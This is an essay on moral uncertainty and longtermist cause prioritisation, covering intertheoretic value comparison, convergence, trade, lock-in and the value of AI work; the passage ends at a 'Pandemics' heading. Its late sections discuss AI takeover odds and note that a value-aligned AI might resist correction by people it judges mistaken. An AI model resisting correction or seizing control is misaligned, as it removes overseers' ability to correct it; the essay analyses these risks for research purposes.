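Suppose we must choose between a population of 4 people with a welfare of 50 each and one of 16 people with a welfare of 25 each, and we have equal credence in the total and average views. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so it has the higher expected value. But we could multiply every value on the average view by a million without changing how that view ranks any options, and then the smaller population would have a far higher expected value.

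### Two options and three views

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* shows how much the choice of unit matters. Its example splits credence equally among three views: the linear view, a view with a ceiling, and a view with both a ceiling and a floor. Both views with a ceiling let good offset bad.

| Future | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
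| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The safe option has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future.

| View | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.0501 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
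| Ceiling and floor | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Ceiling only | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −999.3 |

If we assume that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three views, these scores are already in the same unit and we can average them:

Safe: (0.0501 + 0.77 + 0.77) ÷ 3 = 0.53

Ambitious: (0.6 + 0.6 − 999.3) ÷ 3 = −333

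The ambitious option does so badly because of one number, the −10,000 on the ceiling-only view. The ambitious option would beat the safe option only if its chance of leading to the worst future were below about 1 in 20,000.

Forethought also tries matching the views in pairs. On both the linear view and the ceiling-only view, each extra bit of misery counts in full, and the two agree about every choice in which only misery is at stake. It is therefore natural to assume that the worst future is equally bad on both, which means multiplying every value on the linear view by 10,000. The two ceiling views agree about every choice among futures at least as good as extinction, so their values can stay as they are. The averages become:

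Safe: (500.9 + 0.77 + 0.77) ÷ 3 = 167

Ambitious: (6,000 + 0.6 − 999.3) ÷ 3 = 1,667

A statistical method gives a much closer result. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) proposes rescaling the views so that their values have the same variance, a measure of spread. To do this, we divide each view's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. In Forethought's version of the calculation, the safe option wins narrowly.

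That result depends on the probability we give each future when we measure the spread. If we treat the four futures as equally likely, the standard deviations are 0.71 on the linear view, 0.79 with a ceiling and floor, and 4,330 with a ceiling only. The ambitious option then wins by 0.46 to 0.35. If we instead give 10% to the best future, 40% to common-sense utopia, 49.5% to extinction and 0.5% to the worst future, the safe option wins by 0.645 to 0.634.

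The next table adds three other ways of setting the unit. Each row has its own unit, so values can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

| What is equal on all three views | Safe | Ambitious | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 | Safe |
| Gap between extinction and the worst future | 0.27 | 0.37 | Ambitious |
| Gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 | Ambitious |
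| Gap between extinction and common-sense utopia | 134 | 1,267 | Ambitious |
| Variance, four futures equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 | Ambitious |
| Variance, second set of odds | 0.645 | 0.634 | Safe |
| Nothing overall; views matched in pairs | 167 | 1,667 | Ambitious |

The unit also affects which futures count as a success. If we set the unit by the gap between extinction and the best future, common-sense utopia has a combined value of 0.53, just enough to be mostly-great, and the worst future has a value of about −3,300. The main task is then to avoid awful futures, and after that a modest, happy survival is good enough. If we match the views in pairs, common-sense utopia is worth only 0.00026 of the best future, which is near-zero, and the worst future is only twice as bad as the best is good. The most important standard is then reaching a large share of attainable value.

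### Is the best future a good yardstick?

Forethought rejects fixing the unit by the best future because the result would depend absurdly on astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the linear view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better. If the gap between extinction and the best future has to stay the same size, the value of everything else on that view must shrink. Someone deciding whether to help a fixed number of people would then have to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight, just because astronomers had discovered more galaxies. The same objection applies to fixing the unit by the worst future.

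Equal variance avoids this problem only if the odds used to calculate the variance don't change as we learn about the universe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore propose using the odds a person would give before seeing any evidence. But those odds should include universes far larger than ours, perhaps with infinite potential value. On the linear view, most of the variance would come from those universes, so what we can do in this one would matter very little. Forethought acknowledges a similar argument for giving the linear view little influence over what we do.

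The case for equal variance is that it gives every theory equal influence. If we assume that the total and average views agree about worlds containing one person, the total view will determine almost every real decision, even for someone who thinks the average view is much more likely. If we assume they agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will determine almost every decision instead. Equalising the gap between the best and worst options doesn't solve this, because it gives more influence to theories that sort nearly all options into two classes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a view on which lying is always wrong. Under this method, one lie is as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so she mustn't lie to a murderer to save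 her family.

It's less clear why theories should have an equal say, since they can't be treated unfairly as people can. If little is at stake on some theory, a fair calculation should presumably reflect that. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree with each other about whether we can learn anything from equal say about how theories really compare. Their case for equal say is stronger as a way to stop one theory from deciding everything.

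### When one theory decides everything

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers five ways of setting a common unit of value across views. Under all five, the best future is at least as good on the linear view as on a view with a reasonable ceiling. This suggests that, when choosing among options better than extinction, we should usually give the linear view more weight than our credence in it alone would imply.

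A view that places far more value on the future can determine a choice even when we give it little credence. Greaves and Ord compare the total view with a view on which only people alive today matter, and assume that the two agree about the value of helping someone alive today. Suppose seven billion people can each give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. Together they would give up the equivalent of 7 million lives. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion new people each century, the expected gain is 700 million lives. The total view therefore determines the choice for anyone whose credence in it is more than about 1% of their credence in the other view. In a similar calculation about settling 100,000 planets, a credence of about 1 in 100 million is enough.

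Greaves and Ord show that the total view also outweighs the average and variable-value views when the possible future population is large enough. As that population grows, the stakes on the total view grow without limit, while the stakes on these other views do not. A rival view can avoid being outweighed only if its reasons for the opposite choice also grow without limit.

The ceiling-only view can counter the linear view in this way because it sets no limit on how bad misery can be. In the example where the views are matched in pairs, if the remaining credence is split evenly between the two ceiling views, the ambitious option wins when credence in the linear view is above about 8%. If we drop the ceiling-only view but keep the same units, a credence of about 1 in 32,000 is enough. With a more realistic figure than 0.0001 for common-sense utopia, and a correspondingly larger unit for the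 linear view, practically any credence above zero would be enough.

This is awkward for people who accept a ceiling in order to avoid fanaticism. If they give the linear view even a little credence and match the views in pairs, fanaticism returns, because a tiny chance that an extreme theory is true then dominates their decisions.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, discuss an even more extreme case. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He is 99% sure that utilitarianism is right, but gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the expected value of lying is minus infinity. Refusing to lie also has an expected value of minus infinity, because he should give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, so the calculation can't tell him which to choose.

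Doug could avoid this by giving such theories no credence, but then no evidence could ever change his mind, which seems overconfident. The main reply from MacAskill and colleagues doesn't make the problem smaller. They say that it also arises with uncertainty about facts, such as whether there is an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution there either.

They also suggest dividing credence among different ways of comparing theories. For the safe and ambitious options, this splits the linear view into two theories, one with its original unit and one with a unit 10,000 times larger. The ambitious option wins if the version with the larger unit gets more than about 18% of the credence in the linear view. Someone only moderately convinced by matching in pairs would therefore still have to choose the ambitious option.

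### Acting without a common unit

The simplest alternative is to follow whichever view seems most likely. If that is the linear view, the goal would be a large share of attainable value. If it is the view with a ceiling and a floor, the goal would usually be survival, and if it is the ceiling-only view, the goal would be to avoid awful futures.

Greaves and Ord object that you may have only 10% credence in your favourite theory, so following it could mean choosing an option you are 90% sure is much worse. The answer also depends on how we count theories. In Forethought's example no view is the favourite, but if we count the two ceiling views as one, the combined view has two thirds of the credence and the safe option wins. We still wouldn't know how to choose between preventing extinction and preventing awful futures, because the two ceiling views disagree about that.

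We could instead divide our resources among the views in proportion to our credence in them, so that no single view determines all our spending. In the earlier example, Project A (against extinction), Project B (for a near-best future) and Project C (against awful futures) each rank first on one of the three views. If a third of the money achieves a third of the effect, an even split achieves 62% of the best project's value on the linear view, 61% on the view with a ceiling and a floor, and 31% on the view with only a ceiling. But this only works for things we can divide. If the ambitious option means handing control of the whole future to one institution, a civilisation can't take a third of it.

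Another possibility is to use a voting rule. When theories only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule, which gives an option a point for each option ranked below it, weighted by credence in the theory. With two options this is a majority vote, so the safe option wins by two views to one. Among the three projects, C wins with 4 points, against 3 for B and 2 for A, because it ranks first on the ceiling-only view and second on the other two. Even people who mostly doubt that awful futures should dominate their priorities might therefore agree on work to prevent them.

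That result depends on how bad an awful future is, however. If, on the linear view, an awful future is less than about half as bad as the best future is good, C falls to third place on that view and all three projects tie with 3 points each. Majority votes between pairs of projects then go in a circle, with A beating C, C beating B and B beating A.

In a parliament of views, imaginary delegates hold seats in proportion to our credence in each view, and they can bargain as well as vote. Delegates for a view with a low ceiling care a lot about securing the first few happy star systems and hardly at all about distant galaxies. They could leave those galaxies to the delegates for the linear view in return for a safer path. Delegates for the ceiling-only view would insist on strong protections against suffering. This deal would combine all three standards, as long as some available plan can deliver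 every part of it.

Bargaining doesn't fully avoid the problem of finding a common unit. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that any deal that can't be improved for one view without making it worse for another is equivalent to maximising some weighted sum of the views' values. In two well-known bargaining rules, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, those weights depend on which options are available. Unless one view alone determines the result, no method of this kind can prevent both delegates from exaggerating and the outcome from changing when someone adds an option that nobody would choose.

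## Whether surviving societies reach a great future unaided, and whether early action lasts

If nearly every surviving society went on to reach a near-best future, preventing extinction would be the main task on any moral view, including the linear one, because there would be little else to improve. Survival would also come first if nothing else people do today had lasting effects. Someone who expects later generations to undo every change in values or institutions has little reason to work on such changes, however poor the future looks by default.

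### Would people come to want what is good?

A narrow target is easier to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether most people with power would come to hold accurate views about what makes the future good, and would then act on them. This requires people who want to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be something they now find strange. Someone who helps the poor because she thinks it is best may lack this motive, and would then carry on unchanged if she learned that something else was better. If nearly everyone had this motive and accurate views, even a global dictator might produce a great future, and a surprising number of people who read Forethought's drafts believed this.

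Agreement today is weak evidence that people would agree on what makes a future great. People with very different outlooks all value health, wealth and freedom, but these things help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks a good life means getting what you want will both support curing a disease. Once there are no diseases left, the first might want to fill the world with minds in unbroken bliss that have hardly any desires, and the second might see little point in creating them. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views have had little chance to diverge, and could end up much further apart after more of it.

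Past moral progress is also weak evidence that societies will reach a great future unaided. We judge history by the values it left us with, so it naturally seems to have been heading towards them. Much of the progress also came from people protesting against their own mistreatment. Chickens can't protest, and designers could create digital minds that never complain.

Factual disputes and errors in reasoning may account for a lot of moral disagreement, and superintelligent advisers could settle the disputes and point out the errors. But people would have to want that advice and follow it. Politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook. And few people would cancel their partner's birthday present because they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they would want to spend the money on strangers.

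Forethought argues that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, AI might help people find them, but the truth could be so alien that nobody wants to act on it. Many people already fail to act on their moral beliefs, for example by giving less to charity than they think they should. If there are no such truths, "good" means something like what each person would want after ideal reflection, and there is no reason to expect different people to reach the same answer. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences is best, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently.

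The example of the two utilitarians works only if the best experiences are far better than the next best, since otherwise each could think the other's future excellent. Forethought's later paper on Dichotomy leaves open whether a strong version of that premise is true, so the case against convergence is less secure than it looks.

Society might also reach a great future without anyone aiming for one. Butchers and bakers who care only about their own income have helped make the world rich. But self-interest gives people no reason to create extra happy lives that don't benefit them, and can give them reason to create miserable servants.

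### What very rich people would do with their surplus

A more hopeful argument begins with wealth. After AI has automated the economy, the people who decide how society uses its resources could be millions or billions of times richer than people are now. Most people care at least slightly about doing good, and they have only so many uses for money themselves. MacAskill represents this with a "quasilinear" utility function:

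U(x, y) = f(x) + y

Here x is what a person uses for themselves and y is what they use to do good. The function f rises more and more slowly, while each extra unit of y adds the same amount.

Suppose, for example, that the satisfaction from spending one more dollar on yourself is 1,000,000/x, where x is the number of dollars you have already spent on yourself, and the satisfaction from giving a dollar away is always 1. You would spend your first million dollars on yourself and give away the rest. Someone with $50,000 would give nothing, someone with $2 million would give half, and someone with $1 billion would give 99.9%. In this case, even a faint concern for others would eventually determine how people use almost all of the universe.

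Today's billionaires don't behave like this. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. This probably understates their generosity, since they reinvest most of their income and could give it away later. MacAskill's rough guess is that giving makes up 20–50% of their spending.

There is also a problem with the formula. Some selfish wants may not level off. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want ever more copies of themselves, or collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Some wants are competitive, such as having more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. We can add a term for a want of this kind:

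U(x, y, z) = f(x) + y + b × z

where z is what the person spends on, say, blissful copies of themselves. If b is 1.01, they put their whole surplus into copies and none into doing good. When two wants both grow in a straight line, the slightly stronger one takes everything.

Even if people spend the surplus on their ideals, those ideals may be misguided. Someone could devote a thousand galaxies to shrines, for example. The argument gives good reason to expect that people will spend most of the universe on whatever they tire of most slowly, but much less reason to expect the result to be worth having.

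Patience might help altruists, because people who care about the distant future save more than people who want to consume now, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. But patient people can be selfish or wrong, and the most important decisions may come too soon for slow growth in savings to matter.

### Trading with people who want something else

People who disagree about what is best could still reach a great future by trading. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would then get almost everything it wanted. Forethought thinks this kind of bargain is the most likely route to a mostly-great future if the target is narrow. AI could make such bargains easier by finding deals and enforcing contracts between groups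 that don't trust each other.

Trade works much less well between groups that all want as many galaxies as they can get. They might find a use of resources that suits them all, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But if each group's ideal is very specific, a compromise may be worth little to any of them. For example, two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

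On the linear view, a lot depends on how much altruists own before any trade. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people whose wants never level off as in the population at large. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, then about 1% of this group are altruists. Suppose the altruists all agree on what is good, everyone in the group is equally rich, and the group ends up with nearly all of space. The future would then be worth about 0.01 on the linear view, unless the altruists found ways to use resources that served other people's goals as well as their own.

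The timing of the bargain also matters, because people who still lack comforts might trade their claim to distant galaxies for a longer life and a bigger house. Once they have all the comforts they want, they may want the galaxies as well.

Concentrated power would make a good bargain less likely, because fewer views would be represented. If one person in a thousand holds the right view and rulers are a random sample, there is a 0.1% chance that a single dictator holds it. The chance that at least one of a hundred rulers does is about 10%, and with ten thousand rulers it is almost certain. But dictators aren't a random sample. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) points out that the people most likely to seize global power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. They would also never have to listen to anyone who disagreed.

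Groups that can bargain can also make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Suppose groups use 1% of all resources to carry out threats in the most harmful way possible, and use the rest perfectly. On a scale where extinction is 0 and a perfect future is 1, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 if bad counts as much as good. If bad counts 100 times as much, the future is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. Threats do damage even when nobody carries them out, because decent people may give in to them and be less willing to make their own.

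The next table gives Forethought's judgment of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future if power is widely spread and some people hold the right view.

| If the right view has | Groups carry out some threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling, with good offsetting bad and similar weight for each | Likely | Likely |
| A ceiling, with good offsetting bad but far more weight for bad | Unlikely | Likely |
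| A ceiling, with good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling, with similar weight for good and bad | Uncertain | Unlikely, unless others value the same uses of resources |
| No ceiling, with far more weight for bad | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless others value the same uses of resources |

(Forethought calls the case with no ceiling and similar weights "uncertain" because it might turn out that others value the same uses. It doubts that they would.)

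The last column looks too optimistic for views that count good and bad separately. On those views, suffering in a handful of star systems can ruin a vast civilisation, and people could cause that much suffering through neglect without threatening anyone. For people unsure of their moral views, the table still supports trying hard to prevent threats, even at some sacrifice. It also supports making sure that views with a low ceiling are satisfied, because that takes such a small share of the universe.

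These arguments have changed MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1% of what is possible. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after studying them more closely. He doesn't expect survivors to reach a great future unaided, but he no longer thinks it almost impossible.

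### Protecting worlds that are already on course

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has co-written work on how AI could make values permanent, raised a different problem in the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary. If value is the product of many factors, correcting one of them leaves the others wrong. A project could multiply the future's value by ten and only raise it from 10⁻¹⁰ of the best possible to 10⁻⁹. But there may be worlds where better reasoning, greater wealth and easier bargaining tend to correct every factor, and success there is worth nearly as much as the best possible future. Shulman therefore thinks most of the impact lies in protecting those worlds from disruptions, such as a permanent dictator with bizarre ideas.

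MacAskill replied that it depends on the number of factors: "If 100, then yes. If 5, then maybe not." To see why, suppose there is a 10% chance that our world is heading for the best feasible future unless something disrupts it, and a 90% chance that our world is fragile.

If the fragile world is worth 10⁻¹⁰, multiplying its value by ten adds about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the expected value of the future. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of disruption from the other world adds 10⁻⁷, more than a hundred times as much. But if the fragile world depends on only five independent factors, it is worth about 0.05 in Forethought's simple model. Raising the average of one factor from 0.5 to 0.51 then adds about 0.0009, as much as removing a nearly 1% risk of disruption from the other world.

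MacAskill suggested that people could also make a difference in a fragile world by acting when society has got every factor right but one, or by improving many factors together. Moorhouse added that making the factors more correlated also raises the future's expected value, and that this could include preventing the kind of disruption Shulman has in mind.

Even if Shulman is right, it doesn't follow that survival is all that matters, because humanity could survive under his whimsical dictator, and preventing that outcome is work on flourishing. His argument favours guarding against a few very bad outcomes over perfecting the details. MacAskill accepts the argument for worlds that do well because people converge on the right values, but rejects it for worlds that count as doing well only because value has a low ceiling, since that would require comparing stakes across moral views that may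 not share a unit of value.

Forethought uses similar reasoning to address whether you should seek as much power as possible if other people won't converge on your values. Suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power and the future is on course to be worth 10⁻⁸ of what it would be if you held all of it. Making yourself a hundred times as powerful could raise that fraction to about a millionth. Now suppose instead that humans, AIs and aliens would all tend to converge, with an 80% chance of survival and an F of 10%. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would then do about as much good as the hundredfold gain in power did in the first case, and Forethought thinks a person could do better than that.

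This assumes that having all the power without convergence would be worth as much to you as the best feasible future with convergence. MacAskill suspects it would be worth less to him, because without convergence his considered values would probably be closer to common sense and less concerned with the size of the universe. Someone who wants as many galaxies as possible in either case can't give that reply.

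### Do changes to values and institutions last?

In the symposium that Tremlett hosted, Mogensen argued that extinction is permanent, but later generations can reverse improvements in values and institutions, so he expects these improvements to "wash out" unless some event locks them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much and said the answer might depend on what counts as lock-in.

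MacAskill expects lock-in to happen in one of two main ways. The first is through institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work. Forethought takes this argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. For example, a government or alliance that dominated the world might want to keep its constitution for good.

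1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads an original copy to check that their goals haven't drifted. This is as if Americans could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

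Rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way if each could check the other's AI systems.

People have always had to hand power to successors who might disagree with them, but rulers who never age won't need successors. Parents and governments may also be able to choose the values of the next generation, most of whom could be digital, so a dictator might design every citizen to be loyal and have little need for secret police.

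The first step requires solving alignment, but the campaigner Greg Colbourn objected in the symposium that nobody has shown this to be possible for a superintelligence. If he is right, an AI takeover is the more likely lasting outcome, and values chosen by humans would be unlikely to last.

The second route is space settlement. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets there first can keep it. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to every other reachable galaxy, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was strongest at the start, and an auction would favour the richest, so lock-in would happen without anyone intending it. This argument holds only if defence keeps its advantage even after all the important weapons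 have been invented, and in the past attackers have eventually found ways around castles and trenches.

The point of no return might come well before either route is complete. A government that is safe for ten years could use that time to make itself safe for another twenty, then forty more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". An early change also doesn't have to last if it influences a later event with lasting effects, which MacAskill compares to billiards. For instance, a law on asteroid mining might shape the rules for claiming stars and then become irrelevant.

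### How fast effects would have to fade

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) models how much it matters if the effects of early action fade. It compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk. Tarsney makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the second option raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In the model, a surviving civilisation then spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star.

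From then on, some event could cancel the difference the donor made. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway, or a new one might arise where the old one had died out. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the difference still stands after t years is e^(−rt). The value of the donation is

p × ∫ D(t) × e^(−rt) dt

where p is the change in the probability of survival and D(t) is how much better it is, at time t, for a civilisation to exist than not. D grows roughly with the cube of time as the settled region expands.

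| Cancelling events per year (r) | Average wait for one | Value compared with spending on health |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.0003 |
| 0.000135 | 7,400 years | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 47 million |

The break-even rate is much stricter if humanity never leaves the solar system, at about one cancelling event in 80 million years. Less pessimistic assumptions about what the donor can achieve would make the rate easier to meet.

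Tarsney notes that the model can also describe attempts to improve values or institutions, so we can use it to quantify Mogensen's worry. Suppose the benefits of better institutions last 10,000 years on average and those of preventing extinction last 100,000. For the same change in probability and the same yearly benefit, preventing extinction is worth about 10,000 times as much. A tenfold difference in duration could therefore outweigh all but the most extreme of MacAskill's estimates of how much larger the problem of flourishing is.

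But we don't know how long better institutions will last, and even a small chance that they last far longer can account for most of the expected value of creating them. If there is a 1% chance that they last 100 million years, that chance alone is worth 100 times as much as the certainty of 10,000 years. So work on flourishing doesn't require lock-in to be likely, but it does require a real chance of lock-in and some idea of which institutions to lock in, since a bad constitution that lasts a million years does harm for just as long. Tarsney also warns that once we allow for uncertainty of this kind, the case for working on the far future may rest on minuscule probabilities of enormous gains. That concern would apply to a one-in-a-billion chance, but not to a 1% chance.

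Extinction may not be as permanent as Mogensen suggests either, because another species on Earth or an alien civilisation might take humanity's place. If each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, roughly in line with Forethought's estimates, there is only a 25% chance that our region of space stays empty. Preventing human extinction would then mostly change who lives there. If the replacements would do as well as us, preventing it would be worth about 75% less than if nothing could replace us.

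People who think that only extinction has lasting effects need a separate reason to prevent an AI takeover. If their reason is that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, they can hardly call it hopeless to judge whether one human government would lead to a better future than another.

### Can anyone make a difference?

MacAskill compares causes by the size of the problem, how neglected it is, and how much progress extra effort would achieve (its tractability). He roughly estimates that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel. He concedes that tractability is the most likely weak point in his case.

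He also thinks the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large, so his figures, taken literally, make work on it about 100 times as valuable. But he concludes only that the two are roughly comparable, which suggests he doesn't trust the figures much.

His evidence for neglect includes an estimate, based on the official value of a statistical life, that Americans would pay a trillion dollars to reduce the risk of extinction. In Tremlett's symposium, Christopher Clay objected that governments spend much more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, which suggests that they mainly want to avoid blame. Tremlett added that the US would spend far more than the official value implies to free a few hostages. These are good reasons not to rely on the estimate. But the argument depends only on the comparison, and people clearly care far more about staying alive than about how someone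 uses a distant galaxy.

Some work on flourishing isn't neglected. Many people already worry about dictatorship, though few work on how to stop someone from using AI to stage a military coup. Tyler John, in what he calls a cynical view, sees attempts to change the long-term future as power grabs on behalf of certain values. Powerful people will resist anyone who competes with them now, so he would look for changes that shift power only in the distant future, which hardly anyone is fighting over yet.

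Progress could be slow for several reasons. Rights for AI systems or rules for space need laws and probably treaties, whereas a company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against pandemics without anyone's permission. People who profit from AI systems may actively oppose giving them rights. The field of AI safety took many years to build, and a new field might not be ready before superintelligence arrives. MacAskill thinks this kind of work looks more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

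MacAskill also argues that causes seldom differ in tractability by more than about a factor of 100. Suppose each doubling of resources normally solves another 10% of a problem. If a problem is ten times harder, each doubling solves 1%, so it takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve 10%. If a problem is ten times easier, one doubling solves all of it, and important problems that easy rarely stay unsolved. The argument is less convincing for very hard problems than for very easy ones, because extra resources may not help at all with some problems. MacAskill thinks work on flourishing has none of the usual signs of this.

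MacAskill is more impressed by the history of AI safety. A decade ago the field looked hopeless to him, with almost nowhere to work or donate, and now it has dozens of good organisations. People could start on flourishing the same way, with small present-day versions of the problem, such as what values to give current AI systems or who may mine asteroids. But AI safety is only one field, which MacAskill chose knowing that it had grown, and fields that stayed hopeless are harder to remember. Its growth also shows that a field can absorb money and talent, but not that it has made the distant future better.

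### Is viatopia a fourth standard?

If nobody can yet say what a near-best future looks like, humanity may be wiser to aim for viatopia, MacAskill's name for a state from which later people could find one. In one version, often called the "long reflection", humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes its time over irreversible decisions.

A society that makes decisions well might keep doing so, because it would want to leave the future to people who decide at least as well. Early improvements to its decision-making could then last without locking in any particular goal. But a bad process could sustain itself in the same way. A sincere and thoughtful dictator might reflect for a thousand years, hear only from advisers who shared the same starting assumptions, and confidently settle on something nearly worthless. Nobody has a full list of what a good process needs, and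 leaving out one essential element could be as harmful as choosing the wrong goal.

Survival, a share of attainable value and the avoidance of awful fates are all standards for judging how the future turns out. Viatopia is a stage along the way, and its value depends on where it leads. If it has a 60% chance of leading to a near-best future worth 1 and a 40% chance of leading to thin survival worth 0.05, its expected value is 0.62. If the chance of thin survival is instead 39%, with a 1% chance of an awful future worth −100, its expected value is −0.38. Viatopia is better described as a strategy than as a fourth standard, because people would still need one of the other standards, or a moral view, to say whether it is good enough.

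This strategy could attract people who disagree about the goal. Those who care most about survival would welcome its low risk of catastrophe, and those who want a near-best future would welcome its careful reflection. People who fear awful fates have more reason to hesitate, because keeping many futures open may keep terrible ones open too. They might insist on a permanent ban on torturing digital minds before agreeing to leave everything else undecided, and such a ban would be a form of lock-in.

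## What each standard implies for work on AI

Most work on AI changes the odds of several futures at once. A treaty that slows AI development, for example, could make an AI takeover less likely, give governments time to write better laws and postpone the settlement of space. To choose between projects, we have to ask which futures each one makes more or less likely, and how much those changes matter under our standard for a good enough future.

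Most current proposals fall into seven kinds of work: aligning AI with human intentions, preventing engineered pandemics, stopping people from using AI to seize power, slowing AI development, deciding the legal status of digital minds, making rules for space, and making the outcome less bad if alignment fails.

### Before and after an AI takeover

Alignment work makes it more likely that humans, rather than AIs, will control the future. How much it also reduces the risk of human extinction depends on what AIs would do with people after taking over. In a comment on Tremlett's *Announcing* (2025), which introduced a forum debate about extinction, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would have about a one in three chance of killing nearly everyone within a century. MacAskill thinks the human species would probably survive a takeover, perhaps with a probability of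 80% or more. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he argues that AIs would need only a slight motive to spare us, such as nostalgia, a promise they had made or a wish to study us, because our whole civilisation uses only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources.

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have a one in three chance of causing human extinction, so cutting the risk of takeover by 3 percentage points would cut the risk of extinction by 1 point. If humans instead have an 80% chance of surviving a takeover, the same work would cut the risk of extinction by 0.6 points. People who accept AI successors would count alignment as preventing extinction only if the AIs that would otherwise take over are worthless.

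Some work on AI aims to make the outcome less bad if alignment fails and AI takes control, rather than to make that less likely. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) distinguishes three approaches to AI safety. Control means an AI can't do harm even if it tries, corrigibility means it lets people correct it, and value-alignment means it wants good things. Only value-alignment still helps once an AI has taken over. Depending on its values, the AI could use the stars to make paperclips, to torture simulations of its enemies or to build a flourishing AI civilisation. It might also leave humans a free and happy society on Earth and take everything outside the solar system for itself.

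If value has a low ceiling, that last outcome could be nearly as good as any other, provided the AI did nothing terrible beyond Earth. On the linear view, the happy society on Earth would add almost no value, so the future would be about as good as whatever the AI built elsewhere.

Value-alignment would also help in futures where humans stay in charge, because leaders will rely on AI advice. Forethought compares this to a president who has advisers of good character instead of cronies. But an AI that pursues the good, whatever that turns out to be, may resist correction by people it thinks are mistaken. Forethought accepts that this could be a major trade-off. It also expects companies to prefer models that make predictable moral judgments and avoid controversy.

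In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor writes that alignment work is probably good for people who mainly want to avoid awful fates, and that he expects it to help more if researchers take certain precautions. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, aligning AI with human intentions seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. An obedient AI would carry out a cruel owner's orders, while a disobedient one might have no reason to make anyone suffer.

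### Pandemics

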